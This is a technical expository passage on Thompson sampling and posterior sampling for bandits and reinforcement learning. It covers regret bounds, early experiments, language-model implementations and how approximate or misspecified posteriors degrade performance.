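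E[f(A*) − f(A)] = E[f(A*) − U(A*)] + E[U(A) − f(A)]

The first term on the right is almost never positive, because U is very likely to be at least f. The second term is the distance between the upper bound and the true average for the arm the program plays. This distance is at most the width of the arm's confidence interval, provided that the interval contains the true average. The program's expected loss in a round can therefore be large only if it plays an arm whose average is still uncertain, and playing that arm reduces the uncertainty.

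It remains to add up the widths. After n plays of an arm, its interval has a width roughly proportional to 1/√n, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. With T plays divided among K arms, the total is largest when each arm gets T/K of them, which gives 2√(KT). Russo and Van Roy's full bound is

2K + 4 · √(K · T · (2 + 6 · ln T))

when there are more rounds than arms. The logarithm is the price of intervals wide enough to be reliable in every round. Bubeck and Liu used the same decomposition with a more careful choice of U to remove it.

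Thompson sampling never computes U, which appears only in the proof. This is an advantage over methods with an uncertainty bonus, which pick the arm with the highest U and so depend on how well their designers chose U. The proof for Thompson sampling holds for every possible U at once, including the best one.

The proof also shows why the program that chose arms in proportion to their known success rates, with no maximization step, did so badly. Its confidence intervals have zero width, but the arm it chooses does not have the same distribution as the best arm, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The feedback loop is just as necessary as maximization, because without it the intervals would never shrink.

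### Regret as the price of information

The confidence-interval argument treats learning about any arm as useful. A program only needs to know which arm is best, however, and it may be able to find that out without learning every arm's success rate. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, use this to obtain a different bound on Bayesian regret:

√(Γ · H(A*) · T)

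T is again the number of rounds. H(A*) is the entropy of the best action, a measure of how uncertain the program is at the start about which action is best:

H(A*) = −Σ P(A* = a) · ln P(A* = a)

The entropy is zero if the program already knows the best action and ln K if all K actions are equally likely to be best. Γ is an upper limit on the information ratio, which for a single round is

(expected regret)² / (expected information gained about A*)

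The information gained is the reduction in entropy. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information about the best action. If the ratio Γ is small, expected regret can be high only in rounds where the expected information gain is also high.

The proof takes three steps:

1. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in each round is at most the square root of Γ times the information gained in that round.
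2. For a given total amount of information, the sum of these square roots is largest when every round provides the same amount. The total regret is therefore at most √(Γ · T · total information).
3. The program can't learn more about the best action than it was missing at the start, so the total information is at most H(A*).

We can apply this to the clinic from the first section, where the new drug had a 25% prior probability of being better, which gives an entropy of 0.56. Russo and Van Roy prove that Γ is at most K/2 for K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, so here it is at most 1. For 10,000 patients, Thompson sampling therefore loses at most √(1 × 0.56 × 10,000) ≈ 75 cures on average over the prior. The greedy clinic loses 2,000 cures if the new drug is better, or 500 on average. If that prior probability were 1%, the bound for Thompson sampling would fall to about 24 cures.

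The bound is also much tighter here than Bubeck and Liu's 1,980. H(A*) can be as large as ln K, so theirs can be tighter, but only with more than 10¹⁷⁰ arms.

The information ratio is most useful when one action provides information about others. If the program sees what every action would have earned, Γ is at most 1/2 regardless of the number of actions. If each action has d known features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, Γ is at most d/2. For a million actions with ten features each, treating the actions as unrelated gives a regret bound of about 260,000 over 10,000 rounds, which is useless because regret can't exceed 10,000. Using the features reduces the bound to about 830, so the program can find a good action while trying at most 1% of the million.

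With infinitely many actions, the entropy can be infinite, which makes the bound useless. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) instead measures how much the program must learn to find a nearly optimal action. When similar actions have similar rewards, approximate knowledge of the true hypothesis is enough, and it requires far less information than exact knowledge.

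Even so, Thompson sampling is not the best possible method. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, complain that the way it balances exploration against reward "remains a mystery". For two arms, they show that it behaves as if it were solving an explicit optimization problem in every round. Let M be the expected reward of the better arm, averaged over the posterior. Thompson sampling's expected reward x is the value that minimizes

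(M − x)² + ν · x

where ν measures the remaining uncertainty about which arm is better. The solution is x = M − ν/2, so the program gives up reward in proportion to its uncertainty and none once it is certain. Qu and colleagues replaced ν with a penalty derived from planning ahead, and the resulting method had substantially lower regret in their simulations. Thompson sampling doesn't plan ahead at all. It comes close to the optimum by acting greedily on one random draw at a time.

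### Early experiments

The experiments that revived interest in Thompson sampling came before most of the theorems about it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) tested the algorithm first on simulated bandits with 10 or 100 arms. Its regret grew logarithmically, at close to the Lai–Robbins rate, and was lower than that of a standard uncertainty-bonus method.

They also simulated a changing set of ten items over a million rounds. With immediate feedback, Thompson sampling had a regret of 9,105, against 24,145 for the bonus method. When feedback arrived only every 1,000 rounds, regret rose to 59,256 for Thompson sampling and 226,220 for the bonus method. The bonus method is deterministic, so it repeats a bad choice until new data arrive. Thompson sampling makes a new draw each round, so it spreads its choices over several items.

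Their advertising test used real web pages, users and a pool of 66,373 adverts, but simulated the clicks, because nobody can know whether a user would have clicked on an advert that the site didn't show. Each hour the program chose adverts for about 13,000 page visits, with an average of 1,364 eligible adverts per visit, and then updated its model. The test covered four days.

| Rule | Regret in click rate |
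|---|---|
| Random advert | 31.95% |
| Greedy | 5.00% |
| Greedy, with a random advert 0.5% to 2% of the time | 4.98% to 5.22% |
| Uncertainty bonus (three settings) | 4.14% to 4.99% |
| Thompson sampling | 3.81% |
| Thompson sampling with half the posterior spread | 3.72% |

Most of the improvement over random choice comes from learning from past results and choosing the option with the highest estimated reward, which the greedy rule also does. Sampling from the posterior reduces regret by about one more percentage point. Chapelle and Li suggest that the greedy rule did so well because the variation among users and pages already provided some exploration.

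Narrowing the posterior makes the program explore less. In the simulated bandits, this often lowered the average regret, but a few runs went very badly. The theorems above all concern expected regret, which doesn't show such differences between runs. Too much narrowing can also raise the average regret. With a quarter of the normal spread, regret in the advertising test rose to 4.45%.

The last test used real clicks from Yahoo's front page. For a week in June 2009, Yahoo showed a random sample of visitors an article chosen at random from a pool of about 20, which produced 34 million records. Because the choice was random, Chapelle and Li could use the records to estimate how many clicks any other rule would have received. Thompson sampling did well with updates every 10, 30 or 60 minutes. The bonus method did well with short delays but much worse with long ones, and with an hour's delay Thompson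 sampling was significantly better than the other methods.

Thompson sampling is now a routine tool. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) calls it the most common randomized rule in Bayesian optimization, which searches for the maximum of an unknown function that takes substantial resources to evaluate. *Ballad* (2026) describes a version that learns which of several language models to use when searching for better problem-solving heuristics.

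### What regret does not measure

Regret is measured per round, however long each choice takes to compute, so these bounds don't reflect the computation needed for the maximization step. Russo and Van Roy give an example with infinitely many actions, where each action must satisfy a set of linear constraints and the reward is a linear function of unknown weights. Once Thompson sampling has drawn the weights, it only has to solve a linear program, which is routine. A natural uncertainty-bonus method for the same example has to solve a problem that is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Thompson sampling is also hard to run when the best action is hard to find even under a single known hypothesis. Drawing from the posterior can take a lot of computation too, and Wang designed his version partly to avoid that.

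Regret also compares the program only with the best action on its list. When some actions might be disastrous, Russo and Van Roy suggest restricting the program to cautious actions and measuring regret against the best of those. The guarantees then apply to the restricted list, but they don't show whether it leaves out the actions it should.

Regret also doesn't measure whether the reward is the right one. In their information-theoretic paper, Russo and Van Roy assume that the reward function is "fixed and known", and that the only uncertainty is about the outcomes of actions. In the Yahoo test, the reward was one for a click and zero otherwise. The guarantees for maximizing clicks would be the same if the most-clicked articles were all false.

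## Sampling a whole model of the world in reinforcement learning

In a bandit problem, each choice gives the program new data but leaves the options unchanged. Many decisions also change the situation for later ones. An operation, for example, changes a patient's condition, which affects how likely each later treatment is to work. For such sequences, the reinforcement-learning version of Thompson sampling samples a model of the whole environment instead of a success rate for each arm.

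### The algorithm

The usual formal model of such an environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, an average reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state at every step. A good policy may accept low rewards for a while to reach a better state.

RiverSwim, a standard test problem, has six states in a row. The program starts at the left end, where it can collect a small reward. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds, while swimming right often fails. The right end gives a much larger reward, but the program can't find out that swimming there is worthwhile until it has reached it.

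Malcolm Strens proposed posterior sampling for such problems in 2000, as a heuristic without a performance guarantee. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, supplied a guarantee and the current name, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning. The program starts with a prior over models and divides its time into episodes of fixed length. In each episode it does the following:

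1. Draw one complete model of the environment from the posterior.
2. Compute the policy that would be best if that model were true.
3. Follow that policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the posterior on all the moves and rewards observed.

The program counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. From these counts it computes a posterior in the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. In RiverSwim, a single hypothesis consists of 12 sets of transition probabilities and 12 average rewards, one of each for every action in each state.

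Step 2 is the maximization step, and it takes much more work than picking the highest of a few numbers. If an episode lasts 20 steps, RiverSwim has 2¹²⁰ policies, because the program can choose either of two actions in each of six states at each step. A planner can find the best policy with only 120 comparisons by starting at the last step, finding the best action in each state, and working backwards using the values it has already computed.

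With one state and one step per episode, the algorithm reduces to ordinary Thompson sampling.

### Keeping the draw for a whole episode

The program must not draw a new model at every step, because some discoveries take a long run of consistent actions. Suppose an episode in a corridor lasts ten steps. Each step left earns a reward of 0.01 and each step right earns nothing, but there is a 5% probability that a prize of 1 exists, which the program would reach by taking ten steps right in a row.

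Going left throughout earns 0.1, while going right earns 0.05 on average. A greedy program therefore always goes left, and if the prize exists, the program earns 0.9 less than it could in every episode.

A program that keeps its sampled model for a whole episode goes right in 5% of episodes. If there is a prize, the program takes 20 episodes on average to find it and loses about 17 units of reward in the meantime. If there is no prize, the program learns this on its first trip to the right, which reduces its reward by 0.1.

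A program that draws a new model at every step must draw one containing the prize ten times in a row, because a single step to the left puts the prize out of reach. The probability is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Walking part of the way doesn't help, since the empty corridor provides no evidence about the prize. This program is slightly worse than the greedy one because it also wastes steps on trips it doesn't finish.

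*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) uses a similar chain of N states in which only the policy of always going right has a positive expected reward. Inefficient exploration takes at least on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to find that policy, or about 10³⁰ for 100 states.

### Bounds on regret

Regret is now the expected reward lost compared with always following the best policy. Let T be the total number of steps, H the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Osband and colleagues proved that the Bayesian regret is at most of order

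H · S · √(A · T)

for any prior over models, apart from a logarithmic factor.

As in the bandit proof, the drawn model and the true model have the same distribution given the data, so the best achievable reward is the same on average in both. The expected regret of an episode therefore equals the expected difference between the chosen policy's reward in the drawn model and its reward in the true one.

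We can check this in the first episode of the corridor. There is a 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% chance that the prize exists but the program draws a model without it, and loses 0.9. There is the same chance that the program draws a model with a prize that doesn't exist, and loses 0.1. The expected regret is 0.0475 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.0475. In the second case, the drawn model predicts a reward of 1 and the program receives nothing. The prediction is correct in all other cases, so the expected prediction error is also 0.0475.

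Regret can therefore stay high only while the sampled models mispredict how well the program's policies perform, and following those policies provides the data to correct the models.

The bound applies to regret averaged over the prior. As with bandits, it also limits regret in individual environments. Osband and colleagues use this to show that regret per step tends to zero in any environment with positive prior probability.

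Osband and Van Roy improved the bound to order

H · √(S · A · T)

which is ten times lower for 100 states. This proof requires a separate, independent Dirichlet prior for each action in each state, so learning about one state can't provide information about another. They conjectured that the true rate is √(H · S · A · T).

In September 2026, Goo and Hong removed the restriction on the prior in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that when the rules of the environment can differ from one step of an episode to the next, posterior sampling has a regret of order H · √(S · A · T) under any prior. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters only early on, no method can guarantee a better rate. The conjecture concerns environments whose rules stay the same throughout an episode, so their theorem doesn't settle it.

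These bounds describe how regret grows, but they are poor estimates of its size. For an environment the size of RiverSwim, with 20-step episodes and rewards between 0 and 1, the explicit formula from Osband and Van Roy gives a bound of about 250,000 after 10,000 steps. Regret can't exceed the number of steps, and the bound only falls below that number after nearly ten million steps.

### Comparison with optimistic methods

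Most earlier methods with performance guarantees were optimistic: they considered every model that fit the data reasonably well and planned as though the most favourable one were true. If the results were worse than that model predicted, the program dropped it. Osband and colleagues compared posterior sampling with UCRL2, an optimistic method with similar guarantees, in RiverSwim and in random environments with ten states and five actions. The table gives total regret over 10,000 steps, from 20 simulations of each case.

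| Environment | Posterior sampling | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no restarts | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random, no restarts | 7,300 | 113,000 |

Without restarts there are no natural episodes, so the program sampled a new model whenever the number of times it had tried some action in some state doubled.

Osband and Van Roy attribute the difference to how practical optimistic methods handle many uncertain quantities. Suppose an action leads at random to one of 100 states, and the reward estimate for each state is typically off by 0.1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, so the average over the states is off by only about 0.01. An optimistic method that raises every estimate by 0.1 overrates the action by 0.1. Posterior sampling avoids this because a random draw is too high for some states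 and too low for others, so these errors mostly cancel too.

A cleverer optimistic method could account for the cancelling, but they suspect it would take too much computation. They also prove that if an optimistic method has a Bayesian regret bound with the standard type of proof, posterior sampling has a bound at most about twice as large. This includes methods that nobody has invented yet.

They then ran posterior sampling on their chain with 2 to 100 states, using ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes. It learned the best policy in every run. Its learning time grew roughly with the cube of the chain's length, while UCRL2's grew roughly with the fifth power, so doubling the chain makes learning take about 8 times as long with posterior sampling and 32 times as long with UCRL2. The pair had chosen these environments to be as hard as possible, so they were not typical draws from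 the prior.

Small tables of states are a poor model of most real problems, as Osband and Van Roy stress. A city or a conversation has too many possible states for a program to learn about each one separately.

### Environments without a table of states

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) do not use a table of states. They define an environment as any rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the entire history of actions and observations. An environment may be only partly observable, never return to an earlier situation, or change its behaviour after a million steps. The program needs a countable list of possible environments that includes the true one, with a positive prior probability for each. The list can include every computable environment.

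Without episodes, the program needs another rule for how long to keep a draw. Leike and colleagues discount future rewards and use the effective horizon, which is the number of steps that carry all but a small share ε of the remaining discount weight. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before and ε is 1%, the horizon is about 460 steps. The program draws an environment from the posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one horizon, and repeats with a smaller and smaller ε.

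They prove that the expected gap between this program's value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment on the list. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2016, explains why by dividing the environments on the list into three groups. The first group contains good environments, whose best policies also work well in the true one, so drawing them does no harm. Environments in the second group predict more reward than the true one can provide. When the program draws one of these and follows its policy, the disappointing results lower that environment's probability. Environments in the third group predict too little reward, and they lose probability when a good draw earns more than they predicted.

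An agent that averages over all environments and maximizes the expected reward has no such guarantee. AIXI, the best-known theoretical agent of this kind, explores too little to overcome a bad prior. Leike and colleagues note that with a sufficiently bad prior, AIXI can follow almost any poor policy forever, as long as the policy yields some reward. Sampling a single environment makes an agent test possibilities that it might ignore if it averaged over all of them.

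That testing can also be wasteful. In one of their examples, a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 rounds, a program that always takes the safe arm collects 1 less than it would by always taking the best arm. Thompson sampling collects about 50 less because it spends rounds searching for the best arm.

The theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes, and it allows infinitely many mistakes as long as their probability tends to zero. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a path to a higher reward might open at any future time, so the program has to keep checking it. If the path is still closed, the program would do best to turn back after one step. Instead it keeps following its draw, which was essential in the corridor but here makes it take a second step and lose more reward.

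Two further conditions are needed to show that the average regret per step also tends to zero. First, the environment must be recoverable, meaning that a program that switches to the best policy late can still get nearly all the value available from then on. This rules out environments where mistakes are irreversible. Second, the discount weights must be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the time elapsed.

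This theorem is the closest formal match to the sampling in Scientist AI. Leike and colleagues allow a prior over all computable environments that favours short descriptions, as Scientist AI's prior does. The theorem would apply if the sampled theories predicted the results of every action, and if someone added a reward and a planner that followed each sampled theory for long enough. However, it assumes exact sampling and perfect planning, and no real computer could do either over all computable environments.

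### Language models as the parts

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) assigns three steps of the algorithm to separate language models. The "posterior" is a written summary of what is known and how uncertain it is. One model reads the summary and writes a single plausible hypothesis. Another chooses the actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true. After the episode, a third rewrites the summary based on the results. None of the prompts tells a model to explore.

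In Wordle, for instance, the player has to find a hidden five-letter word, so each hypothesis is a candidate word. The three-model program had lower regret in this game than three other designs for language-model agents. Even with a stronger language model, DeepSeek-R1, the best rival design did not beat posterior sampling with GPT-4o by a statistically significant margin. The three-model program also did best at finding a three-digit code from 720 possibilities in eight attempts, with feedback showing which digits were right.

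The quality of the draw mattered a good deal. In a bandit problem with five arms, one with a success rate of 0.6 and the others 0.4, the sampling model often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, which made the program nearly greedy. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a language model's output, brought the program's behaviour closer to real Thompson sampling. At a temperature of 1.2, the program had slightly lower regret than the standard algorithm over 100 rounds, but with only 20 runs, Arumugam and Griffiths don't claim it is better.

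Planning was the weaker part. On a RiverSwim shortened to three states, regret with GPT-4o grew almost as fast as if the program had learned nothing. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, the program matched the standard algorithm, but it failed again when one more state was added. The program sometimes failed even when the hypothesis it had drawn was accurate, because the acting model misread the probabilities or took the small reward instead of swimming upstream. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

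Even a perfect implementation would still have a limitation of Thompson sampling. Arumugam and Griffiths tested a problem in which one of ten arms pays 1 and the other nine pay nothing, while an eleventh arm pays a small amount that reveals which arm is best. If the fourth arm is best, for example, the eleventh pays 1/8. A sensible player would try the eleventh arm first, but Thompson sampling never chooses it because that arm isn't the best under any hypothesis. A variant that weighs expected regret against information gained solved the problem at once.

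In 2026, *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* presented the three-model design as a template for other agents.

### Where the preference enters

A sampled model of RiverSwim includes a table of average rewards. These are predictions of a signal, just as the transition probabilities are predictions of movements. As in the clinic, the goal comes from the instruction to maximize reward, not from the model. A planner that minimized reward could use the same table to avoid the right end of the river.

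A theory of the world can also leave out the forecast of reward. *WorldLLM* (2025) describes a program that uses language models and Bayesian inference to find theories in ordinary language that help it predict the results of each action. The reward is always zero in its environments. The theories are just as useful for prediction, but a planner that maximized reward would have no reason to prefer any action.

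A puzzle with locked boxes separates the theory of the world from the choice of action even more clearly. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) had language models write hypotheses as short computer programs that take a key and a box and return whether the key will open the box. The programs don't include a goal of opening boxes. A separate rule uses the weighted hypotheses to pick the key and box whose result is expected to be most informative. Another rule could use the same hypotheses to pick the most or least likely pair to open.

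Putting the planner outside the language model can also improve decisions. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) tested this in a simulated coding task by asking a language model for the probabilities of various outcomes and giving its answers to a standard solver. The solver decided as well with these estimates as with the true probabilities, and better than the language model did on its own. The method uses estimated probabilities instead of draws from a posterior, but it divides the work in the same way. The language model supplies the probabilities, and whoever runs the system sets the penalty for each move and outcome.

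Some recent methods inspired by posterior sampling don't have this separation. *POETS* (2026) describes an ensemble of language-model policies that approximates Thompson sampling without explicit beliefs about rewards, although the regret bound for exact sampling doesn't carry over to it. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. It draws a prompt that determines how the robot behaves, then uses the results to refine the choice of later prompts. Both methods draw a way of acting from policies that reward has already shaped. Giving such a system a different goal would require retraining the policies, whereas a program that draws theories needs only a new reward function for its planner.

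## How approximate or mistaken posteriors change the result

The regret bounds assume that the program draws from the exact posterior and that its prior gives the truth some probability. The clinic meets both conditions easily because it has only two hypotheses. A system that samples theories of the world from a neural network might meet neither, because the network only approximates the posterior and may leave out the true theory. Such a system could be a much weaker optimizer than textbook Thompson sampling, depending on the kind of error it makes.

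### Where the proofs need an exact posterior

Let f give the true average reward of each action and g the average reward under the drawn hypothesis. If x* is the action that really is best and x is the action the program takes, the regret of one round is

f(x*) − f(x) = [f(x*) − g(x)] + [g(x) − f(x)]

The first bracket is the best reward in reality minus the best reward under the draw. It averages zero when the posterior is exact, as in the proof for reinforcement learning. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) makes the same point. With an exact posterior, then, only the second bracket remains, and it shrinks as the program learns from the actions it takes.

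Draws from an approximate posterior may regularly underrate the best action. The first bracket then stays positive, and the program may never correct the error, because low draws can keep it from trying that action.

### Errors that do not shrink

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, simulated two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The prior was misleading, with means of 0.1 for the better arm and 0.9 for the worse one. They compared exact Thompson sampling with two approximations that kept the posterior's centre but multiplied its standard deviation by 4.5 in one case and 0.3 in the other. Over 100 rounds, both approximations had more regret than the exact version.

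The narrow posterior explores too little. Suppose the program has learned that the worse arm's average reward is 0.5 and has not yet tried the better one. A draw from the exact posterior for the better arm exceeds 0.5 about 21% of the time, but a draw from the narrow posterior does so only 0.4% of the time. The wide posterior explores too much. After fifty typical trials of each arm, exact Thompson sampling would choose the worse arm in about 0.6% of rounds, and the wide version would choose it in about 29%.

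A posterior that is too wide by a fixed factor still narrows as data arrive, so that program eventually settles on the better arm. Phan and colleagues also proved that with some approximations, Thompson sampling never settles on the better arm, even if the approximation error is always tiny. They measured this error with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact posterior Π and the approximation Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the mistakes that can occur while it stays small are different for each order.

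KL(Π, Q) mainly penalizes an approximation Q for leaving out what is likely under the posterior Π, so Q can keep a little extra probability on the wrong arm forever. With an error of 0.01, the program can keep choosing the worse arm in 1% of rounds. If the success rates are 0.7 and 0.4, the regret over a million rounds is about 3,000, compared with about 22 from the Lai–Robbins formula.

KL(Q, Π) mainly penalizes an approximation Q for giving weight to hypotheses that are unlikely under the posterior Π, and Q can drop a hypothesis altogether. Suppose the posterior gives the worse of two arms a 95% probability of being better. An approximation that always chooses that arm has an error of only ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05. If results from that arm give no information about which arm is better, the posterior and the error stay the same, and the program never tries the other arm.

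A little forced exploration fixes the second mistake. Phan and colleagues had the program choose an arm at random with probability 1/t in round t, which amounts to about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds. They proved that if exploration fades slowly enough, as it does here, the posterior converges to the truth, and the approximation then has to follow. Once the worse arm has a one-in-a-million posterior probability of being the better one, an approximation with an error of 0.05 can choose it at most about 0.6% of the time, and this limit keeps falling.

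Forced exploration can't repair an approximation that is too wide, because the program makes poor choices even with good data. Phan and colleagues checked this by giving each approximation the data that exact Thompson sampling had collected. The narrow version's regret fell considerably, while the wide version's hardly changed. In a test with 50 arms, forced exploration also reduced the regret of two common approximate methods, one of which represents the posterior with an ensemble of only five models.

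### Approximate samplers that keep the guarantee

A small error can ruin Thompson sampling, as Phan and colleagues proved, but it doesn't always. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) presents an approximate sampler that keeps regret logarithmic in the number of rounds. In each round, it starts from the previous round's sample and takes a fixed number of small steps. Each step moves towards hypotheses with a higher posterior probability and adds random noise, so the sampler keeps moving around the likely region instead of stopping at the peak. A version that uses only a small batch of past data at each step needs no more computation in the millionth round than in the first.

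The guarantee has several conditions:

- The reward distributions and the prior must be smooth and log-concave, which roughly means that they have a single peak and no separate bumps.
- The sampler's error must shrink as data arrive. Its steps get smaller, so that the typical distance between approximate and exact draws falls in proportion to 1/√n after n trials of an arm.
- The program must draw from a flattened posterior, which it does by adding extra noise to each sample. Otherwise an unlucky start could make the best arm look bad for too long.

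An example from Mazumdar and colleagues shows why the error has to shrink. Two arms have average rewards of 1 and 0, but with a small probability the sampler returns a value of 2 for the worse arm. If that probability falls only as 1/√n, regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. Logarithmic regret requires the probability to fall at least as fast as 1/n. Occasional large errors like these increase regret much more than small errors in every draw.

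In simulations with good, neutral and misleading priors, the approximate sampler did about as well as exact Thompson sampling. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists several other approximate methods developed to preserve competitive regret bounds.

The first condition is the hardest to transfer to Scientist AI. If two very different theories both explain the data, the posterior has two separate peaks, and a sampler that moves in small steps may take an extremely long time to move between them. GFlowNets build each object from scratch partly to avoid this problem, but they can still miss a peak if they never reach it in training. A sampler that leaves out a good theory makes the second kind of mistake, which some forced exploration can repair.

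### When every hypothesis is false

The prior can also cause errors. If it gives the truth zero probability, so will every posterior, however much data arrives, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what Thompson sampling does when it has two hypotheses, both false.

One of their applications concerns a seller who misjudges how strongly demand depends on price. Suppose a shop believes that it will sell either 12 − p or 8 − p units at price p. The best price is 6 under the first hypothesis and 4 under the second. In reality the shop sells 15 − 2p units on average. At a price of 6 it sells 3, which is closer to the second hypothesis's forecast (2) than to the first's (6). At a price of 4 it sells 7, which is closer to the first hypothesis's forecast (8) than to the second's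 (4).

The best price under each hypothesis therefore produces evidence for the other. The posterior swings back and forth forever, and in this symmetrical example the shop charges each price half the time, so it does no better than it would by choosing at random. Revenue averages 28 at the low price and 18 at the high one, so the shop loses 5 per period compared with always charging the low price.

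Suppose instead that the hypotheses are 24 − 2p and 16 − 2p, under which the best prices are again 6 and 4, and that the truth is 15 − p. Each price then produces evidence for the hypothesis under which it is best. If the shop starts with even odds, it is equally likely to settle on either price. If it settles on 4, it earns 10 less per period than it would at 6, and it grows more confident that 4 is the best price.

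In the remaining case, one hypothesis fits better at both prices, and the posterior settles on it. Regret then depends only on whether the action that is best under that hypothesis is actually the better one. A program can be wrong about the world and still optimize perfectly well, as long as its errors don't change which action it ranks first. Dai and colleagues also argue that when there are many hypotheses, the posterior is less likely to swing endlessly and usually settles on one or a few of them.

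A prior that merely gives the truth too little probability does less damage, but the damage can still be serious. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) warns that Thompson sampling can be highly sensitive to such a prior, because the program may hardly ever try the best action. The paper analyses a version that relies on a learned sequence model, and its regret bound shows that an imperfect model adds a loss per round that does not fade with time. However, *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports simulations with four differently shaped priors, in which the shape affected the early rounds but regret soon grew at the same slow rate with all four.

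### Failures with an exact posterior

Thompson sampling can also fail when its posterior is exact. Zhang and Combes (2021), in *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions*, studied programs that choose a combination of many parts, such as a route made of road segments.

Suppose a delivery van can take either of two routes with ten segments each, and earns a point for every segment it completes on time. The van is always on time on route A, while each segment of route B has a 90% chance of being on time, so A earns 10 points per trip and B averages 9. The program that chooses the route starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior on each segment's on-time probability and records the result of every segment driven.

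If the program has only driven route B and knows it well, its draws for B add up to about 9. Its draws for the ten untried segments of A could each be anywhere between 0 and 1, so they typically add up to about 5. The probability that they add up to more than 9 is 1/10!, or about one in 3.6 million. With a single segment per route, the probability would be 10%.

The program may still try A in the first few rounds, while it has little data on B. If it doesn't try A then, it probably never will. Zhang and Combes proved that regret can grow exponentially with the number of segments. In their simulations with 14 segments per route, more than a tenth of runs took at least 50,000 rounds to try the better option even once. Choosing at random would have worked better in those runs, and methods with an uncertainty bonus had far lower regret.

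Trying each route a fixed number of times at the start does not solve the problem in general. After one trip on A, each of its segments has a Beta(2, 1) posterior with a mean of 2/3, so the draws for A add up to about 6.7, even though the van was on time on every segment.

These results are consistent with the Bayesian regret bounds. Under the uniform prior, the probability that an untried route is worth more than 9 points is one in 3.6 million. The program is right to ignore A if its prior is right, and problems like this one hardly affect an average over the prior. But they matter a great deal for worst-case regret, and in practice people often choose a uniform prior because they have no better one.

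Thompson sampling can do much better with a deliberately wrong posterior than with the correct one. In *Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits*, Zhang and Combes (2024) replaced the beta distributions with slightly widened normal distributions centred on the observed averages. After one trip on A, the draws for that route centre on 10 instead of 6.7. They proved that regret grows polynomially with the size of the problem under this change, whereas it can grow exponentially with the correct posterior.

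### Flattening and tilting

The normal distributions help because they make the program explore more. Giving the data less weight also increases exploration, because it flattens the posterior. In *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (2023), Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues raise the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, for example, 28 successes and 12 failures count as 14 and 6. They proved near-optimal regret bounds for this method under mild conditions on the prior. In their experiments, moderate flattening also made very bad runs less severe when the main danger was settling on an arm almost as good as the best.

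Flattening the posterior has limits when each action has many features. If the average reward is a weighted sum of d features, the best worst-case bounds for such methods grow as d√d, while the best possible rate is d. With 100 features, the extra factor of √d is ten. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) shows that this class of methods cannot avoid it.

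Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, removed the extra factor by tilting the posterior towards hypotheses that promise high rewards. In each round, the program multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by

exp(λ · m)

where m is the highest reward available under that hypothesis, up to a cap, and λ sets the strength of the tilt.

In Zhang's example, a safe action has an average reward of 0.5 under every hypothesis. A second action has an average reward of 1 under the true hypothesis and at most 0.4 under all the others. Suppose there are a million hypotheses with equal prior probabilities. Plain Thompson sampling takes the safe action unless it draws the true hypothesis, and the safe action provides no information about which hypothesis is true. Over 10,000 rounds, the algorithm has only a 1% chance of ever trying the second action.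 If it never does, its total reward is on average 5,000 lower than if it had taken the second action every round.

With λ = 0.01, the odds of the true hypothesis against any other rise by about 0.5% per round. The program will typically try the second action after about 1,700 rounds, having lost about 850. By then the tilt has multiplied those odds by about 5,000, although the program has received no evidence for the true hypothesis.

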